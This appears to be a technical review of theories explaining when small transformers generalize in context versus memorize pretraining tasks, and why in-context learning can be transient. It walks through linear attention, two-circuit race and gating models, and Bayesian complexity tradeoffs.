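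Bai and Huang compare 10 prompts with 100 at d = 10 and L = 100. With 10 prompts, the training loss drops almost to zero while the test loss rises from the start. With 100 prompts, both losses fall throughout. Gradient descent simulations follow the predicted curves. Neither case shows transient generalization, in which the test loss falls first and rises later.

They also call the number of prompts "task diversity", but M equals N in their model, so the effect of having too few tasks cannot be separated from the effect of having too little data. With 10 prompts, for example, M/d is already 1, the threshold of Lu and colleagues, but N/d² is only 0.1. With so few prompts, the layer can fit each one exactly, and it memorizes the prompts themselves rather than the tasks.

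When Bai and Huang remove weight decay and keep only the d² main weights, the flat directions disappear at N = d², and the layer begins to generalize after that point. This matches the double-descent threshold in N, not the one in M. They add that their transition is not strictly a phase transition, because their layers and datasets are finite.

The same group's earlier paper, *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (Li, Bai and Huang, 2025), has the same set-up and limitation. A spin glass is a magnetic material in which the forces between atoms are random. Li and colleagues treat the layer's weights as the atoms' magnetic orientations (spins), and the training data determine the forces between them. With d = 10, the weights settle near a multiple of the identity matrix, which is the right answer for long prompts, when there are 1,000 training prompts but not when there are 10. The change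 between the two cases is smooth. For the 10-prompt case, a flat valley is a better picture than the landscape with many local minima that Li and colleagues describe, because the loss is quadratic and never curves downwards.

### What linear attention cannot store

A more serious objection to all these models is that linear attention cannot become the memorizing predictor, however long it trains. The memorizing predictor's exponential weights let it switch almost completely from one stored task to another when the evidence changes. Linear attention multiplies u by the same matrix Γ for every prompt, and no choice of Γ reproduces that switching.

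In the example with two stored tasks, w = +1 and w = −1, the tasks have mean zero and mean square one, as does the standard normal distribution. So with unlimited training prompts, linear attention learns exactly the same weights from the two tasks as from the whole continuous distribution. Given the single pair x = 1 and y = 0.5, a layer trained on one-pair prompts estimates w as 0.15 in both cases, compared with 0.96 for the memorizing predictor and 0.40 for ridge regression.

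Lu and colleagues show that for large d, the layer's expected loss depends on the set of tasks only through its mean and its second moment S. Below the threshold, the layer retains the span of the pretraining tasks rather than the individual tasks. If w₁ is a pretraining task, the layer handles 2w₁ about as well as w₁, although 2w₁ never occurred in training.

Unlike the transformers in the original puzzle, a linear attention layer that generalizes has already reached the lowest training loss it can. When M is much larger than d, the matrix S is nearly the same for the M tasks as for the continuous distribution, so specializing to those tasks would barely lower the layer's loss. The layer therefore has no memorizing solution to return to later in training, and it cannot produce the rise in novel-task loss that Panwar and colleagues and others observed. A model of that rise must be able to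 represent both the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, as the kernel models of Turnbull and Simon can.

The result still shows that a learner can generalize to new tasks without seeing tasks close to them. A number of tasks proportional to d is enough for a learner that picks up only the second moment of the task distribution, even though covering the space of tasks would take exponentially many. This fits the roughly linear growth of M* with d that Raventós and colleagues measured, but not their much larger constant. Their experiment varied d and the prompt length L together, and the theory separates the two effects. With long prompts and plentiful data, the linear threshold depends on the number of directions in which tasks vary and not on L, so doubling the prompt length alone should not change it.

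## Classification with two subcircuits that learn at different speeds

Unlike linear attention, the small transformer that Nguyen and Reddy analyse can both memorize and generalize. Its attention layer can copy an answer from the prompt, and its feed-forward network, which processes one position at a time, can store answers in its weights. Both start learning when training begins, and in this model the outcome depends mainly on which learns faster.

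### The task and its two solutions

The task is the item-label problem described earlier, in which a prompt lists L labelled items, usually 100, and then repeats one of them without its label. Each of the M training items is a vector of 63 random numbers with a permanent label of +1 or −1. Nguyen and Reddy draw 128 prompts at each training step, so N here is the number of prompts drawn so far.

The network can copy the final item's label from the prompt or recall it from its weights (in-weights learning). Prompts made of new items test copying, and prompts made of training items test recall if the final item does not appear earlier in the prompt.

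Every training prompt in this task contains the answer, so a network can avoid all training errors either by copying perfectly or by recalling perfectly. Unlike in regression, there is no need to explain why generalizing networks stop above the lowest training loss. A theory of this task has to explain which solution training reaches and why that depends on M.

### Two assumptions

Nguyen and Reddy replace the transformer with a minimal model based on two assumptions. They do not derive the model from the transformer, so the case for it depends on how accurate its predictions are.

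They first assume that attention and the feed-forward network work independently. Each produces a logit, a score that is positive for the label +1 and negative for −1. The model adds the feed-forward logit z_mem and the attention logit z_att, so the probability of +1 is σ(z_mem + z_att), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The feed-forward network receives only the final item, so z_mem can only reflect recall.

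The other assumption reduces all the attention weights to two numbers, β and w:

z_att = w × Σⱼ aⱼℓⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(β xⱼ·x) / Σₖ exp(β xₖ·x)

Here x is the final item, xⱼ and ℓⱼ are the items and labels in the prompt, and aⱼ is the share of attention on item j. The number β sets how much more attention goes to items that resemble x, and w sets how much the copied label counts. In high dimensions, xⱼ·x is close to 1 for the matching item and close to 0 for the others, so the match gets a share of e^β / (e^β + L − 1). With L = 100, this share is 1% at β = 0, the same as for any other item, and reaches one half at β = 4.6.

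### The loss early in training

Training starts with β and w near zero. Let φ be the recall logit for a training item, with its sign reversed for items labelled −1, so that a positive φ always favours the right label. Angle brackets denote an average over the M items. Expanding the loss for small attention logits, and keeping terms up to order 1/L, gives

loss ≈ ⟨log(1 + e^(−φ))⟩ − (c₁/L)(e^β w − c₂w²/2)

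with c₁ = ⟨σ(−φ)⟩ and c₂ = 1 − ⟨σ(−φ)²⟩ / c₁

The quantity c₁ is the average probability that recall alone gives to the wrong label. It starts at 1/2 and falls towards 0 as the feed-forward network memorizes. Meanwhile c₂ rises from 1/2 towards 1.

The term e^β w is the sum of two parts. The first, (e^β − 1)w, comes from attending to the match more than to other items. The second, w, is present at β = 0, when attention only averages the labels in the prompt. If 55 of the 100 labels are +1, the final item's label is +1 with probability 0.55, because that item is a random pick from the prompt. This slight bias favours a positive w before the network can match anything.

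Gradient descent on this loss gives

dw/dt = (c₁/L)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/L) w e^β

The label bias raises w, a positive w raises β, and the growing factor e^β then accelerates both. Copying accuracy therefore stays near chance for a long time and then jumps.

At this stage, the recall circuit affects the copying circuit much more than the reverse. The first term of the loss comes from recall and contains neither β nor w, and the second term is smaller by a factor of L. Until attention learns to copy, the feed-forward network therefore memorizes almost as if attention were absent. But memorizing shrinks c₁, which multiplies both equations, so copying is learned more slowly. Although the two logits add, attention has little error left to learn from on items that recall already gets right.

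Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* for two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks, under simplifying assumptions such as perpendicular embeddings. Once memorization is complete, the gradient for the copying circuit shrinks to approximately a fraction f of its former size, where f is the share of prompts that cannot be answered correctly from memory. If 10% of prompts end in a token that never recurs, and 5% of the rest break the token's usual association, then f = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145, and the gradient is about a seventh of its former size. In the item-label task, every training prompt can be answered from memory, so f is zero, just as c₁ is when memorization is complete.

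### The time needed to learn copying

Suppose first that M is infinite, so that memorizing is impossible and c₁ stays at 1/2. Training starts from w = 0 and β = β₀, a small number that depends on the random seed. While w is small, the term c₂w is negligible. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dw/dβ = 1/w, and hence w² = 2(β − β₀). The second equation becomes

dβ/dt = (c₁/L) √(2(β − β₀)) e^β

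Separating the variables and integrating from β₀ to infinity gives

(1/L) ∫ c₁ dt = √(π/2) e^(−β₀)

and with c₁ = 1/2, the time needed to learn copying is

t_copy ≈ L√(2π) e^(−β₀)

The integral runs past the range where the expansion is valid, but this matters little because about 84% of the time passes before β has risen by 1. For L = 100 and β₀ = 0, the formula gives about 250 units of time. Each unit is a fixed but unknown number of training steps, so the formula predicts ratios of times but not step counts. Doubling L doubles the time, and lowering β₀ by 0.5 multiplies it by 1.65.

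### The race with memorization

With finite M, c₁ falls during training, and the same integration gives a condition for the time T at which the network learns to copy:

2 ∫₀ᵀ c₁ dt = L√(2π) e^(−β₀)

The left side at first increases at the same rate as training time, then slows down as the feed-forward network memorizes. The network learns to copy when the left side reaches the value on the right. Let T_mem(M) be the value at which the left side stops increasing, which Nguyen and Reddy interpret as the time needed to memorize M items. The network learns to copy only if t_copy is less than T_mem(M).

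In the capacity-limited case, the feed-forward network is too small to memorize all M labels, so c₁ never reaches zero and the clock never stops. The network then always learns to copy eventually, and M* is the smallest number of items that the feed-forward network cannot memorize.

A larger feed-forward network can memorize every item, at which point learning stops. The threshold M* is then the number of items for which memorizing takes as long as learning to copy. In this speed-limited case, a network with enough capacity to memorize every item can still generalize, because it learns to copy before it finishes memorizing.

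The clock also keeps running if item frequencies fall off slowly with rank, because rare items that the network has not memorized then dominate the loss and c₁ declines too slowly to stop it. *On the Importance of Gating* (2026) describes a similar situation in a simplified version of Mamba, a network that carries a running summary of the prompt instead of using attention. Memorization can solve only part of the model's retrieval task. The model either learns in context quickly or first spends a long time on a memorization plateau, depending on the initial strength of the gating, which controls what enters the summary. The model eventually leaves the plateau, as Nguyen and Reddy's equations would suggest when memorization stays incomplete.

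To find out which case applied to their own network, Nguyen and Reddy trained feed-forward networks separately to memorize between 500 and 50,000 items and measured c₁ over time. The clock stopped at a finite reading throughout this range, so speed was the limit. The reading followed a scaling law:

T_mem(M) ∝ M^ν, with ν ≈ 0.7

Setting this equal to t_copy gives the threshold:

M* ∝ L^(1/ν) e^(−β₀/ν)

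With ν = 0.7, the exponent 1/ν is 1.43. Doubling L doubles the time needed to learn copying. To double the time needed to memorize too, M has to grow by a factor of 2^1.43, or about 2.7.

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so it does not predict the threshold of about 10,000 items at L = 100. The exponent ν is measured, and Nguyen and Reddy know of no theory that predicts it for ordinary feed-forward networks.

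### How general the exponent is

An exponent below 1 means that a larger training set needs fewer presentations of each item, which is odd when the labels are unrelated. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the same effect in convolutional networks trained on photographs with random labels. To reach 95% training accuracy on n images, a network needed about a + b/n passes through the data, with a ≈ 35 and b ≈ 75,000. The cause is unknown, but the effect does not depend on shared structure in the images, because it also appeared when random pixels replaced them.

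With a fixed batch size, the total number of updates is proportional to an + b. The local exponent of that expression rises from about 0.6 for their smallest dataset, of about 3,000 images, to 0.96 for their largest, of 50,000. Their networks and data differ from those of Nguyen and Reddy, but the result suggests that 0.7 may hold only over one range of M.

*The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that memorization time grows in proportion to the number of training points when a network with one hidden layer is trained on the denoising problem behind diffusion models. If ν were also 1 in the item-label task, doubling L would only double M*.

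### Six tests on the transformer

Nguyen and Reddy then tested six predictions on the full transformer. They measured an exponent of 1.41 for the growth of M* with L, close to the predicted 1.43. This agreement is impressive because the prediction used a value of ν from feed-forward networks trained without an attention layer.

To measure how long copying takes to learn, they replaced all the items at every step, which makes M effectively infinite, and recorded when accuracy on new items passed 95%. Over about 100 seeds at each context length L, the median time grew linearly with L, as predicted. It also grew linearly in a two-layer transformer. The times had the predicted long tail, with a few runs taking far longer than the rest. If β₀ is normally distributed across seeds, the exponential in the formula turns modest differences in β₀ into large differences in time.

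The same sensitivity explains why seeds split into two groups near the threshold, as they did in about 250 runs with M = 9,666. Each seed has its own t_copy, and the clock's reading climbs quickly and then flattens. Seeds whose t_copy is clearly below the final reading therefore learn fairly early, and those whose t_copy is above it never learn. Only the few seeds whose t_copy is just below the final reading learn late.

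A fifth prediction concerns the losses on the two tests after the network has learned to copy. If the prompt contains a match, the loss is about e^(−w). If it doesn't, attention settles on some arbitrary item, whose label is wrong half the time and then costs about w. The average loss on the recall test is therefore w/2, which gives

recall-test loss ≈ −½ log(copying-test loss)

For example, a copying loss of 0.001 should go with a recall loss of about 3.5. Once the network has lost copying and relies on memory, the same relation should hold with the two losses swapped. Runs in which copying appeared and later faded followed these curves closely.

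The last test removed the label bias by giving every prompt exactly 50 labels of each kind. Copying is just as useful as before, but nothing pushes w upwards at the start. The attention part of the loss becomes −(c₁/L) w(e^β − 1), which has a saddle point at w = β = 0. Depending on the starting values, training leads either to copying or to negative values of both w and β. When both are negative, attention shifts away from the matching example, and the network predicts the opposite of the remaining labels' average. This prediction is only weakly informative, because removing one label from a balanced set leaves the opposite label with a majority of one.

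In about 20 runs at each M, far fewer transformers learned to copy from balanced prompts, and M* was much higher. Some runs stalled at intermediate accuracy. The idea that networks copy when they run out of room to memorize does not explain this, since balancing the labels does not change how much they have to store.

These tests cover one task and mostly one small network. The theory also treats different items as exactly perpendicular, which is a poor approximation for 63-dimensional vectors when prompts are long enough. None of the tests directly changes how fast a circuit learns. Later work on Markov chains does, and in that setting Gibson and colleagues find one threshold set by learning speed and another set by capacity.

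### How weight decay removes copying

Once the network has learned to copy, β and w are large and the loss simplifies to c₃e^(−w), where c₃ = ⟨e^(−φ)⟩ is close to 1 before memorization and falls towards 0 as the network memorizes. Memorization continues, but extremely slowly, because its gradient now contains the small factor e^(−w).

Weight decay on the attention layer adds a penalty λw²/2, and w then follows

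dw/dt = c₃e^(−w) − λw

It settles where the two terms balance, at we^w = c₃/λ. As memorization slowly lowers c₃, it lowers this balance point too. With λ = 0.001, the strength of weight decay that Nguyen and Reddy used to reproduce transience in the minimal model, the solution is:

| c₃ | w | Probability of the right label from copying alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 0.995 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 0.85 |
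| 0.001 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.0001 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Copying fades when c₃ drops to about λ. Accuracy on new items falls further than the last column suggests, because by then the feed-forward network adds a large logit whose sign is unrelated to the items' labels.

Without weight decay, dw/dt is always positive, so w keeps growing at an ever slower rate and copying never fades in the model. Nguyen and Reddy reproduced transience in the full transformer by applying heavier weight decay to the attention layer than to the feed-forward network. Stronger decay on attention made copying fade sooner. Copying lasted until the end of training when the decay was too weak, and the network never learned to copy when it was too strong.

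The 2023 image experiments by Singh and colleagues only partly fit this explanation. Copying still faded when they applied weight decay to the attention layers alone, as the model predicts. It lasted longer when they applied weight decay to the feed-forward layers or to the layers that process the images, which makes sense if those layers store the labels. But copying also faded with no weight decay, which cannot happen in the minimal model. Nguyen and Reddy say that the effects of weight decay on each circuit are hard to separate in larger networks, but this doesn't explain why copying faded in runs without weight decay.

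### A gate that picks the better predictor

Copying could also fade because recall eventually becomes more accurate. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, develop this idea with a model that mixes two predictors:

prediction = α × recall + (1 − α) × copying

The recall predictor is a table with a separate entry for every item. The copying predictor averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to the labels of items that resemble the final one. The gate α lies between 0 and 1 and can differ between prompts.

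A table entry improves with the number n of training prompts that end in its item. With C possible labels, its excess loss over the best possible prediction shrinks roughly as ((C − 1)/2) × log(n)/n. Copying has a lower limit on its loss, because attention in this model has limited sharpness and always gives some weight to irrelevant labels. With ten possible labels, a prompt of eight examples (four of them irrelevant), and the settings that Chan and colleagues use for illustration, this limit is about 0.13. Recall reaches that level after roughly 200 prompts per item, if we count only the leading term of its excess loss.

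An ideal gate would switch from copying to recall for each item at this point. Common items reach this point first, so a network can recall their labels while still copying those of rare items.

A network in training predicts each new prompt before learning from it, so its loss on that prompt is a fair test of its error on future prompts, which can't be measured directly. Chan and colleagues use this to prove that a gate can learn the right choice. They bound the regret, which is the total extra loss compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. If the regret grows more slowly than the number of prompts, the average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice.

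The guarantee is weaker than it looks for the experiments in this field because it depends on prompts repeating. The gate's regret is of order √(KN), where N is the number of prompts seen so far and K is the number of distinct prompts, counting the context as part of the prompt. If almost no prompt repeats, K is close to N and the bound grows in proportion to N. The gate then has to apply what it learns from one prompt to similar ones, and Chan and colleagues add an assumption that it does so when they extend the argument to continuous inputs.

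The two theories also differ on whether the threshold M* changes with more training. In Chan and colleagues' model, if N prompts are spread evenly over M items, each item is the last one in about N/M prompts, and recall dominates copying once that number is large enough. The threshold therefore grows in proportion to N, so copying always fades with enough data, provided recall has the lower final error. In Nguyen and Reddy's speed-limited case, M* stays fixed because a network that finishes memorizing first never learns to copy. Chan and colleagues leave out the time needed to learn copying, so their model cannot give the exponent 1.43.

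They tested their account on two-layer transformers, using fixed datasets of up to about a million prompts with five common and five rare classes. For comparison, they trained one network on prompts that allowed only recall and another on prompts that always contained a relevant example to copy. In the main network, copying faded at about the dataset size where the recall network caught up with the copying network, and it faded sooner for common classes. When they added enough noise to the items to keep recall worse than copying, copying did not fade.

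The pattern did not hold in one experiment on the Omniglot characters, where the network stopped copying with very noisy images even though the recall yardstick never overtook the copying one. The theory also does not predict what happens when both strategies can be perfect. When every prompt contained a relevant example, copying persisted for millions of steps on artificial data but partly declined on Omniglot.

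Chan and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion parameters, to memorize the home cities of eight people. They then stated in the prompt that each person lived in a different, invented city. The original model always repeated the invented city. The fine-tuned model repeated it for four people, gave the memorized city for two, and produced a garbled name for the other two. This shows that memorized facts can override the prompt in a language model, though eight questions are too few to learn much about when this happens.

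### Circuits that share parts

Both theories treat copying and recall as separate circuits. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that the circuits can overlap. They trained two-layer transformers without feed-forward networks on 12,800 Omniglot characters. Each prompt had two labelled images and a third to classify. One of the labelled images showed the same character as the third, usually in a different drawing.

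Copying appeared and then gave way to a hybrid strategy that Singh and colleagues call context-constrained in-weights learning. The trained network had stored each character's label in its weights, but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt. When the label was absent, accuracy was 0.08%. To test which strategy dominated, they swapped the two labels in the prompt. A copying network gives the swapped label, while a network using the hybrid strategy gives the original one. The answers shifted gradually from swapped to original between about 3 million and 20 million training prompts.

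Both strategies use the same second layer, which attends to a label in the prompt and copies it to the output. The first layer determines which label that is. In the copying strategy, it adds information about each image to the label that follows, so the second layer can find the label next to a matching image. In the hybrid strategy, each label attends to itself in the first layer, and the second layer finds the label that training has linked to the final image.

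Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different stages of training. When they gave earlier versions of the network the second layer from the end of training, those versions still copied at the same stages as the original. The behaviour stopped changing when they froze the first layer.

Because of this overlap, the hybrid strategy can help copying emerge. On data that only copying could solve, the network plateaued for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it a second layer from a network trained on the ordinary data. A second layer from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also helped, if they took it after about 10 to 32 million training prompts. Nguyen and Reddy's equations cannot produce this effect, because in them recall can only slow copying down. The equations do fit the finding that copying never appeared once the hybrid strategy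 had fully formed.

Singh and colleagues summarize these interactions in a toy loss:

loss = (‖**a**\*⊗**b**\*⊗**c**\* − **a**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + μ) × ‖**d**\*⊗**b**\*⊗**c**\* − **d**⊗**b**⊗**c**‖² + κ‖**a**⊗**d**‖²

The starred vectors are the targets. The product ⊗ multiplies every combination of entries, so a circuit works only when all three of its vectors match their targets. Copying needs **a**, **b** and **c**, and the hybrid needs **d**, **b** and **c**, so **b** and **c** represent the shared second layer. The constant μ is an error that copying cannot remove, and the last term penalizes having both **a** and **d**.

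Because the first two factors multiply, each circuit slows the other. The gradient for **a** is proportional to the hybrid's remaining error, much as the equations for β and w contain c₁. Once the network copies perfectly, the gradient for **d** is proportional to μ, which is small but positive. The hybrid learns slowly because **d** has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, but it keeps improving, and the penalty eventually drives **a** back to zero. In simulations, copying rises and then fades even without weight decay, but it persists if μ is zero.

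Matching two different drawings of a character is harder than matching identical images, which could be the source of μ. To test this, Singh and colleagues made the matching image in the prompt identical to the final one. Copying then persisted for as long as they trained, both in the two-layer network and in a 12-layer transformer like those in the 2023 experiments.

The result may also reconcile the 2023 experiments with the weight-decay explanation. Nguyen and Reddy's prompts contain an exact copy of the final item, so copying has no built-in disadvantage and fades only if something else, such as weight decay, suppresses it. In the 2023 experiments, the network had to match different drawings, and that disadvantage could be enough to make copying fade without weight decay. Chan and colleagues saw copying persist on artificial data that also had exact matches.

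How much the circuits share probably depends on where a network can store labels. Without feed-forward layers, the attention layers have to do all the computation, including storing labels, which encourages sharing. When Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers, the main results were similar, but with fewer images per character, copying faded and later returned. Musat and colleagues also saw signs of cooperation in three-layer networks without feed-forward layers. Copying circuits that used the same first-layer head seemed to support each other, while circuits that needed one layer for different purposes competed.

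The toy loss is harder to use for predicting a threshold, because Singh and colleagues simulate it numerically instead of solving it, and because it does not contain M. The length of **d** could stand in for M, since both make memorizing slower, but nobody has worked out how one should depend on the other.

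## Weighting two predictors by loss and complexity

When two circuits share parts, it is hard to model a network one circuit at a time. Wurgaft and colleagues model only the network's outputs, which they treat as a weighted average of the two optimal predictors:

output = p × memorizing prediction + (1 − p) × generalizing prediction

In this model, the weight p depends on the number of pretraining tasks M and on training time N, measured in steps. Each step uses a fixed batch of 64 or 128 new prompts, so N is proportional to the number of training sequences seen.

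Wurgaft and colleagues find p using rational analysis, a method from cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best a learner could do within its limits. The limits they assume are that a network learns less from each training sequence than it could and that it is biased towards simple solutions. They call the model hierarchical because it applies Bayes' rule at two levels. Each predictor uses the prompt to infer the task, and training determines how much weight each predictor gets.

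### From two assumptions to the log odds

By Bayes' rule, the odds of memorizing against generalizing after training equal the prior odds times a likelihood ratio. The likelihoods are the probabilities that the two predictors assign to the training data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

For an ideal learner, the log-likelihood of N sequences under a predictor is −N times the predictor's average loss. The log-likelihood ratio of the memorizing predictor to the generalizing one would then be N × ΔLoss(M), where ΔLoss(M) is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the pretraining tasks minus the memorizing predictor's. This gap is positive for every finite M.

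Real networks learn more slowly than this, typically with a loss that falls as a power law:

loss(N) ≈ loss(∞) + A/N^α

Wurgaft and colleagues sum A/n^α over steps n = 1 to N, which gives a total proportional to N^(1−α). They divide this total by the loss they assume an ideal learner would remove in one step. The result is an effective number of training steps, γN^(1−α), which replaces N in the likelihood ratio. If α = 0.5, for example, four times as much training gives only twice as much evidence.

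This part of the derivation is loose. The sum adds up the excess loss remaining at each step, although Wurgaft and colleagues describe it as the loss removed. The constant γ also contains the predictor's loss, which differs between the two predictors and changes with M. The argument makes a power of N plausible, but the evidence for this particular form is how well it fits.

The bias towards simplicity enters through the prior. A predictor whose shortest program takes K bits gets a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). The exponent β allows for the fact that implementing something in a transformer is not the same as writing a program for it. The log of the prior odds is then −log 2 × (K_mem^β − K_gen^β), where the subscripts stand for the memorizing and generalizing predictors. Writing ΔComplexity(M)^β as shorthand for log 2 times that difference of powers gives

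log(p / (1 − p)) = γN^(1−α) ΔLoss(M) − ΔComplexity(M)^β

Early in training the complexity term dominates, p is close to 0, and the output follows the generalizing predictor. The loss term grows with N while the complexity term stays fixed, so p eventually passes one half. It does so almost immediately when there are only a few tasks, because the loss gap is large and the complexity term is small. With many tasks, training may end first.

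### Complexity as the size of a compressed file

The Kolmogorov complexity of a task is the length of the shortest program for it, which no algorithm can compute in general. Wurgaft and colleagues estimate it by compressing the Python code for each predictor together with any stored numbers the code needs. They first remove comments and unnecessary whitespace from the code and write the numbers as successive differences. They then run four standard compression programs on the combined data and use the smallest result.

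The generalizing predictor stores no tasks, so its file size doesn't depend on M. The memorizing predictor stores a table of all M tasks, whose entries are random numbers. Random numbers hardly compress, so this predictor's file grows roughly in proportion to M.

### The time to transience

Setting the log odds to zero gives the training time N* at which the two predictors have equal weight:

N* = [ΔComplexity(M)^β / (γ ΔLoss(M))]^(1/(1−α))

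The urn problem shows how N* depends on M. Suppose each urn holds eight types of ball in random proportions and a prompt lists 128 draws from one urn. Over the whole prompt, the generalizing predictor loses about 9.2 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms) compared with an observer who knows the proportions. The memorizing predictor must only identify which of M urns produced the draws, so it loses about log M nats, as long as 128 draws are enough to tell the urns apart. The loss gap per prompt is therefore about 9.2 − log M.

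For the complexities, suppose the code for either predictor compresses to 4,000 bits and each stored urn adds 250 bits. The table below uses α = β = 0.5. These values are illustrative, not fitted.

| Tasks M | Loss gap per prompt (nats) | Complexity term | N* relative to M = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.5 | 18 | 1 |
| 32 | 5.8 | 32 | 3.9 |
| 64 | 5.1 | 54 | 14 |
| 128 | 4.4 | 88 | 51 |
| 256 | 3.7 | 137 | 174 |

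Sixteen times as many tasks take 174 times as long to memorize. The slow accumulation of evidence, which Wurgaft and colleagues give as the cause, is not enough by itself to produce this faster-than-linear growth. If the loss gap were constant and the code took no space, N* would grow as M^(β/(1−α)), which is exactly linear for the exponents used here. The growth beyond linear in the table comes from the shrinking loss gap and from the code that both predictors need. At M = 16, that code is half of the memorizing predictor's file, so the difference in complexity at first grows faster than the square root of M.

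At larger M the loss gap becomes the main factor. A prompt of 128 draws is enough to distinguish about e^9.2, or 10,000, different urns. With many more urns than that, the two predictors give nearly the same answers, and the gap eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/M. Once it does, each doubling of M multiplies N* by eight when α = β = 0.5. Wurgaft and colleagues note that the time to transience can approach infinity this way. It remains finite for every finite M because the loss gap never reaches zero.

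The model's critical task count, M*, therefore rises with longer training. For a run that stops at step N, M* is the task count whose N* equals N. In the range of the table, doubling M* takes about 3.4 to 3.9 times as much training. M* grows more slowly here than in Chan and colleagues' gate model, where it grows in proportion to the amount of data, but faster than in Nguyen and Reddy's speed-limited case, where it does not grow.

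### Comparison with trained transformers

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression and classification, using small transformers that represent each token with 64 numbers. For each setting they trained 11 networks, with M ranging from 4 to 4,096, usually for 100,000 steps. They compared the networks' outputs with the formula's predictions across a map of all combinations of M and N. They made 72 such maps, varying the context length, task dimension and feed-forward width.

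In each map, they fitted α, β and γ to the transformer's outputs at 80% of the points and held back the other 20% for testing. The formula's mean R² was 0.97 in regression, its mean agreement with the transformer was 0.92 in classification, and its mean rank correlation was 0.97 in the urn problem.

They also compared p with a more direct measure of where a network lies between the two predictors. Let D_gen and D_mem be the network's distances from the generalizing and memorizing predictors, and D the distance between those two. Then

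relative distance = ½ + (D_gen − D_mem) / 2D

The relative distance is 0 if the network matches the generalizing predictor and 1 if it matches the memorizing predictor. Its correlation with p was between 0.98 and 0.99 in all three problems. This is a weaker check than it may seem, since p was fitted to the same outputs used to compute the relative distance.

All three constants were necessary. Without β, the formula penalizes complexity far too heavily, and without α, it makes memorization much too fast. Widening the feed-forward layers made the transformers memorize more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks penalize complexity less. But they refitted β for each width, so the formula describes the effect of width but doesn't predict its size.

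The formula does not apply at the very start of training, when the network resembles neither predictor. It therefore misses part of transient generalization, in which the loss on novel tasks falls and then rises. The formula produces only the rise, because increasing p can only raise the expected squared error on those tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues start their comparison once a weighted average of the two predictors describes the network reasonably well.

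Observing the switch at higher task counts required much longer training. The runs used 100,000 steps for up to 128 urns, 2 million for 256 and 10 million for 512. The learning rate decayed gradually in these runs, because networks trained at a constant rate often stopped partway towards the memorizing predictor. The measured N* did grow faster than linearly with M, but the last two switches departed from the predicted curve as progress towards memorizing slowed.

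In regression, lowering the learning rate helped when warmup lasted 500 steps but not when it lasted 5,000. According to the formula, p should eventually approach 1, so levelling off below 1 departs from the theory.

### Slow drift at high task counts

Raventós and colleagues found that above M*, extra training moves a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say their results refute this. Even networks that still generalized after 100,000 steps kept moving slowly towards the memorizing predictor, as measured by relative distance.

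Both observations can be true of the same network. If we use squared error and set the distance between the two predictors to 1, the relative distance is the network's position along the line from one to the other. The network also has errors unrelated to either predictor, which add equally to D_gen and D_mem.

Suppose the network's position moves from 0.1 to 0.2 while those other errors fall from 0.5 to 0.1. Its squared distance from ridge regression then drops from 0.1² + 0.5 = 0.51 to 0.2² + 0.1 = 0.14, even though its position has moved towards the memorizing predictor. Its squared distance from the memorizing predictor also drops, from 1.31 to 0.74.

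Here, a falling distance from ridge regression cannot show that a network will generalize forever, and the drift does not show that it will eventually memorize, especially since Wurgaft and colleagues saw other networks stop partway. Their main regression examples have 256 and 512 tasks, and in that range even the small network of Raventós and colleagues eventually turned towards memorizing. A stronger test would look for the drift in a network trained on far more tasks than its own measured threshold. In contrast, Gibson and colleagues have evidence from Markov chains suggesting that generalization never ends above some task count.

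### A similar tradeoff from singular learning theory

Carroll and colleagues reached a similar formula from singular learning theory, which studies statistical models, including neural networks, where many different parameter settings give the same predictions. They start from Bayesian inference over a network's weights instead of over two ready-made predictors. After n training samples, the log-probability of the region around a solution is approximately, up to a constant shared by all regions,

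−n × loss − λ log n

The local learning coefficient λ acts as an effective count of parameters. It is k/2 for an ordinary model with k parameters, and lower for a solution whose weights can change in many directions without raising the loss. Such a solution occupies more of the weight space, which makes it more probable when data are scarce.

If memorizing has the lower loss but the higher λ, the region around ridge regression stays more probable until n / log n exceeds the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. With a difference of 50 in λ and 0.001 in loss, the switch to memorizing comes at about 670,000 samples. Doubling the difference in λ and halving the difference in loss moves it to about 3 million. In this version the complexity penalty grows only as log n, while the evidence grows in proportion to n.

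Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression with d = 8 and L = 16. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorizing predictor, those trained on 362 or more ended close to ridge regression, and those trained on 182 or 256 ended in between. Transient generalization was clear in networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks.

To estimate λ, they made small random changes to a trained network's weights and measured how much the loss rose on average. This gives the complexity of a solution in a particular network, but the method doesn't work for an ideal predictor that exists only as a formula. This limits the theory to qualitative predictions, as Wurgaft and colleagues point out.

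The estimates partly agree with the theory. For networks that memorize, λ rises with M and passes the value for ridge regression at about the task counts where transient generalization begins. Above 32 tasks, however, λ stops rising. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because these networks only approximate the memorizing predictor. Whatever the reason, the plateau fits poorly with any theory that explains the delay in memorizing by a complexity that grows steadily with M, as the size of the compressed files does.

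They also recorded the step at which the novel-task loss was lowest:

| Tasks M | Step with the lowest novel-task loss |
|---|---|
| 16 | 2,570 |
| 32 | 3,180 |
| 64 | 9,200 |
| 128 | 14,700 |
| 256 | 29,700 |

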